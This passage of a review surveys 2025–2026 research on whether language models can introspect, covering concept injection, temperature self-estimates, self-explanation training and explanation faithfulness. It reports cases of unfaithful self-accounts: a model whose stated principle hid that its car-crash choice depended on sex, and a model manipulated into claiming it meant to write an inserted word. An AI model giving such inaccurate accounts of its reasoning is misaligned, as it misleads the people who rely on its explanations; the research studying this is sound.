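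Comșa and Shanahan apply this to two replies from Google's Gemini models. In one, the model wrote a poem about elephants and said its creative process included having "read the poem aloud several times". It could not have done this, and was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work. They conclude that the description was not introspection.

The other reply was about the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program selects each piece of text from the model's probabilities. When asked to estimate its temperature, the model correctly answered that it was low, citing how consistent and focused its responses had been. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature had affected the text, which had led to the estimate.

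In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this definition is too broad. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly report that she has a fever, and the fever caused her report, but anyone else could have learned of it by reading the thermometer. They would call a process introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

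They then tested whether four models could report their own temperature setting. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentence, and neither did better than guessing.

Song and colleagues are right that reading one's own output is a poor basis for claiming privileged access. Nisbett and Wilson's observers could do something similar. But temperature was an unpromising test of such access, because the setting takes effect only after the network has computed its probabilities. The result is therefore little evidence about whether a model can report states inside the network.

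### Adding a pattern and asking about it

To test reports about internal states, researchers need to know what state the model is in. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by putting the state there himself, a technique called concept injection. He recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. The difference is a pattern that stands for "all caps", which he could add to the activations in an unrelated conversation:

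new activation = old activation + strength × pattern.

Suppose, as an invented example with two numbers, that capitals give (0.9, 0.4) and ordinary text gives (0.1, 0.3). The pattern is the difference, (0.8, 0.1). Adding it at strength 2 to an activation of (0.2, 0.5) gives (1.8, 0.7). The model's input text stays the same.

Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. In his example, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something seemingly related to loudness or shouting. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. Ferrara (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

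Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report:

- **Accuracy:** the description of the state is correct.
- **Grounding:** the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality:** the influence does not pass through text that the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model internally registers that it is in the state before or while reporting it, instead of just turning the state into words.

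Comșa and Shanahan's criterion roughly combines accuracy and grounding. Their temperature example fails on internality, because the model judged from its own text.

Lindsey explains the last requirement with a model that someone has pushed towards the word "love". If asked what it is thinking about, the model might write "I am thinking about" and then "love" only because that word has become more likely. He therefore asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought, since a push towards "love" does not directly produce the answer "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

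An outsider who saw only the prompt could not tell whether Lindsey had injected anything, so a model with even a 20% success rate and no false alarms does better than that outsider. An engineer who can read the activations would be much harder to outperform. Lindsey also warns that the models usually fail, that injection creates conditions unlike ordinary use, and that the rest of a correct report may be confabulated. For example, Opus 4.1 called the injected thought "overly intense", and nobody could check whether that was true.

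Another of his experiments resembles the choice blindness studies. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it did not belong, and the model described the word as an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. This suggests that the model used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to write the word. Someone who can alter those activations can therefore make the model claim that it meant to write a word it did not choose.

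### Whether injection merely disturbs the answer

A sceptic can explain these results without introspection. A strong push to the activations might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any unusual question. Hahami and colleagues found in 2025 that yes-or-no tests of injection partly measure a general shift towards "yes". Alternatively, the model might detect that something is odd without having access to what it is. Singh and colleagues argued in 2026 that the results are consistent with models detecting anomalies in general. According to Ferrara, they found that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input.

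Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tried to rule out a general disturbance as the explanation. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. At first the injection made almost no difference, and the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%. After they added a document explaining how a model might detect such a change, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without.

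The injection barely affected answers to simple factual questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on answers to the question about injection. However, the injection raised the probability of "yes" by as much as 25.8 percentage points on confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, this increase was larger than the increase on questions about injection, so general uncertainty may explain part of the result.

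Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got better evidence by asking the model which of nine concepts they had injected. Readings from a late layer were right far more often than chance for several concepts, including death and truth, but never for cats or bread. A general tendency to answer "yes" could not produce that pattern. However, the document that had helped elsewhere lowered Llama-3.3-70B's detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

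In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which a push towards "yes" would not help the model. They showed it ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word, or "none". They scored only the first fragment of the answer, so the model could not use its own reply as evidence.

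| Model | Correct position, with an injection | Correct "none", without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. When Zou and colleagues injected random patterns of the same size, accuracy fell below 10%, so a disturbance alone was not enough to identify the position. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer, strength and concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

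The researchers then looked for the mechanism among the models' attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer. A group of 32 "gate" heads, about 3% to 4% of the total, influenced whether the model reported any change. One or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the researchers gave the gate heads the values from an injection at one word and the router heads the values from an injection at a second word, the model usually named the second word's position. When they reset the gate heads to their normal values, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads still carried the position.

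Earlier in 2026, Macar and colleagues had found a similar arrangement, in which some features detect an injection and suppress others that produce a default answer of "no". This default could help explain why a model often answers "no" even when its activations show a change.

Ferrara altered the internal computations of eight models with public weights and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.5007 across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs (0.5 is chance). Yet a simple probe that read the activations detected the change with an accuracy of 75% in one model and 95.8% in another. A model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, so the test could detect the ability when it was present.

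Ferrara's models and those of Zou and colleagues all had at most 15 billion parameters, so size does not explain the different results. The results probably differ because Zou and colleagues selected favourable conditions and told the models where to look. Models can apparently report some changes to their activations, but a small change in the method can make this ability disappear.

Zou and colleagues reply to the sceptics that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report meets Lindsey's criteria. This is a reasonable definition, but even a model that detected injected patterns perfectly would not thereby be able to identify the reasons for its outputs. Similarly, a loan officer can notice that she is thinking about a district without knowing whether it affected her decision.

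### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), who include Morris, asked about reasons more directly in *Self-Interpretability*, using a task like the one Morris and colleagues gave people. They invented 100 decision-makers, each facing a different kind of choice. "Macbeth", for instance, always chose between flats. Each option had five attributes, and the researchers gave each decision-maker a random weight from −100 to +100 for every attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

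The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without stating the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked them to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

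Next, they trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on new kinds of choice for which no weights had been instilled, so the models relied on their existing preferences. The table gives the correlations between reported and estimated weights.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
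| Instilled weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Instilled weights, as guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Existing preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The trained models come close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of people. The original models, which were not trained on the choices, could hardly predict the instilled weights, so the trained models' reports did not come from common sense.

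However, the original models were uninformed outsiders. A fair comparison would use outsiders who had seen the same choices as the trained model, as Morris and colleagues' observers had. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the true weights from the models' choices, so an outsider who repeated their calculation would score a perfect 1. The experiment can therefore show that a model's reports are accurate, but not that the model knows more than an outsider who has all the choices and does the calculation. At most, the model might beat an outsider who had to answer without calculating.

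The result for existing preferences needs a comparison with an outsider's guesses even more. Most people would guess that a buyer prefers a larger flat, and a model's existing preferences probably include many ordinary ones like this. An outsider using common sense might therefore have scored well, as Nisbett and Wilson's observers did on judgements of intelligence.

Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training on the choices may have taught the models that Macbeth likes low ceilings, and they may have used that fact both to choose for him and to describe his preferences. Such a description could still be faithful, but giving it would not have required introspection.

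### Training models to describe their own computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared several models that had received the same training to explain one target model, Llama-3.1-8B. The models were trained to describe what an internal feature responds to, predict what would happen if an activation were replaced, and predict whether the target's answer would change if part of the input were removed. The correct answers came from feature labels and from interventions on the target.

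The table shows how well the explainers described features they had not seen in training. The first score measures agreement with the reference descriptions, as judged by another language model. The second, from a harder test on whole activations, measures how well a description predicts where in a text the activation pattern appears. Both scores are out of 100.

| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
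|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (a copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (an earlier version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (a version trained to follow instructions) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (a larger relative) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (an unrelated model) | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Reusing the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target's copy beat both the unrelated model and a relative almost nine times its size. Li and colleagues also report signs of a self-advantage on the other two tasks. But close relatives did about as well as the copy on features, and Song and colleagues found the same for grammar. The advantage seems to come from sharing the target's internal representations and does not require being the same model.

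Part of the gap may also come from converting activations between models. The 70-billion-parameter model uses longer activations than the target, so it needed a converter to process the target's activations. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 63.9 on features when the converter started from random values, and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the converter to match the two models' activations.

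The explainer was also describing an earlier version of itself, because training had changed the copy's weights but not the target's.

Predicting the effect of removing part of the input is the closest of the three tasks to giving a reason. If a trained model refuses a loan and correctly predicts that it would have approved the loan had the applicant's district been left out, it has identified something that influenced the refusal.

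### Explanations that help someone predict the model

Banks normally use models without this special training. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the ordinary explanations of 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

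In one of their seven sets of questions, a model read a patient's details, judged whether he had heart disease, and explained its answer. Another model then predicted what the first would say about a similar real patient who differed in one or two details. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

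If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, it removes 30% of the errors (0.06 / 0.20), so the gain is 30%. Across the 18 models, the average gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

To test whether models explain their own answers better than other models do, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model that came from a different family and had given the same answer.

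| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another family's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But most of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model that had no part in the decision, so most of what made the explanations useful was available to an outsider.

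Even the small remaining advantage may not come from introspection. The other models had only given the same answer to the same question. An outsider with a record of the model's earlier diagnoses might have matched or beaten the model's own explanation. A model's explanation may also reflect its general views about heart disease, which would help predict its other answers even if the model had no access to what produced this answer.

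Most of the models could also have used their own written reasoning, which the outsider did not see. The Gemma models do not write such reasoning, and their advantage was the smallest.

Mayne and colleagues found that between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so its choice depended on sex, which its stated principle had not mentioned.

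That example was not typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled more often if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. The models seem to have had more trouble describing complicated judgements than admitting to bias, at least on these questions. This average result would still not help an applicant who was refused because of her sex and given a misleading explanation.

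### Explanations that keep up with changes in behaviour

Training a model to explain itself can change how it behaves, and then its explanations may be out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this often does not happen. They first recorded how a model, Qwen3-8B, answered questions with and without a cue, such as a hint pointing to one option. They then trained it to answer questions like "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?", using the recorded behaviour as the correct answer throughout. The training minimised

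error in explanations + λ × change in behaviour,

where λ sets how strongly the training discourages the model from changing its other answers.

The model's behaviour changed a little anyway. When its old and new behaviour required different explanations, Guo and colleagues checked which explanation the model gave.

| Task | Explanations that matched the new behaviour |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions with a hint | 79% |
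| Judging a moral dispute told in the first or third person | 82% |
| Deciding whether to refuse a request, given the user's stated role | 63% |

The training examples had described only the old behaviour, so imitating them would have favoured the old explanations. Guo and colleagues also checked that the new behaviour was not just easier for any model to explain. The old model acts as a kind of outsider that is very similar to the new one, which partly answers the complaint that earlier studies compared models that were too different.

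Guo and colleagues also replaced activations at many points inside the model on the questions with hints, and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that the same internal states influenced both. This is some of the best evidence that a model's explanation can depend on what produced its answer.

The effect disappeared when λ was 0. Without that restraint, the model's behaviour drifted further and its explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. The correlation between the internal effects also fell, to 0.53. Guo and colleagues think the training explanations have to stay reasonably close to the model's current behaviour, but one of their experiments, which varied the speed of training, gave evidence against this.

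Peters argued that people's behaviour comes to follow the reasons they have given. Here, the behaviour changed and the explanations followed.

The method has a practical limit because the questioner always names the cue. A bank that already suspects an influence can usually test for it directly, which is more reliable than asking the model. The training would be more valuable if it also led models to mention influences nobody had asked about, but Guo and colleagues' questions did not test for that.

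### The verdict of a recent survey

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues consider the injection experiments the most direct evidence for privileged access. They also note that programs that put activations into words, such as natural language autoencoders, usually work better when they start from a copy of the model they explain.

Against this, they cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which investigators predicted a model's behaviour no better with tools that read its activations than with its transcripts alone. They also cite a study showing that programs can pass standard tests of describing activations without access to the model's internals. Some apparent successes may therefore have come from information available to everyone.

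Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but that it is neither universal nor reliable.
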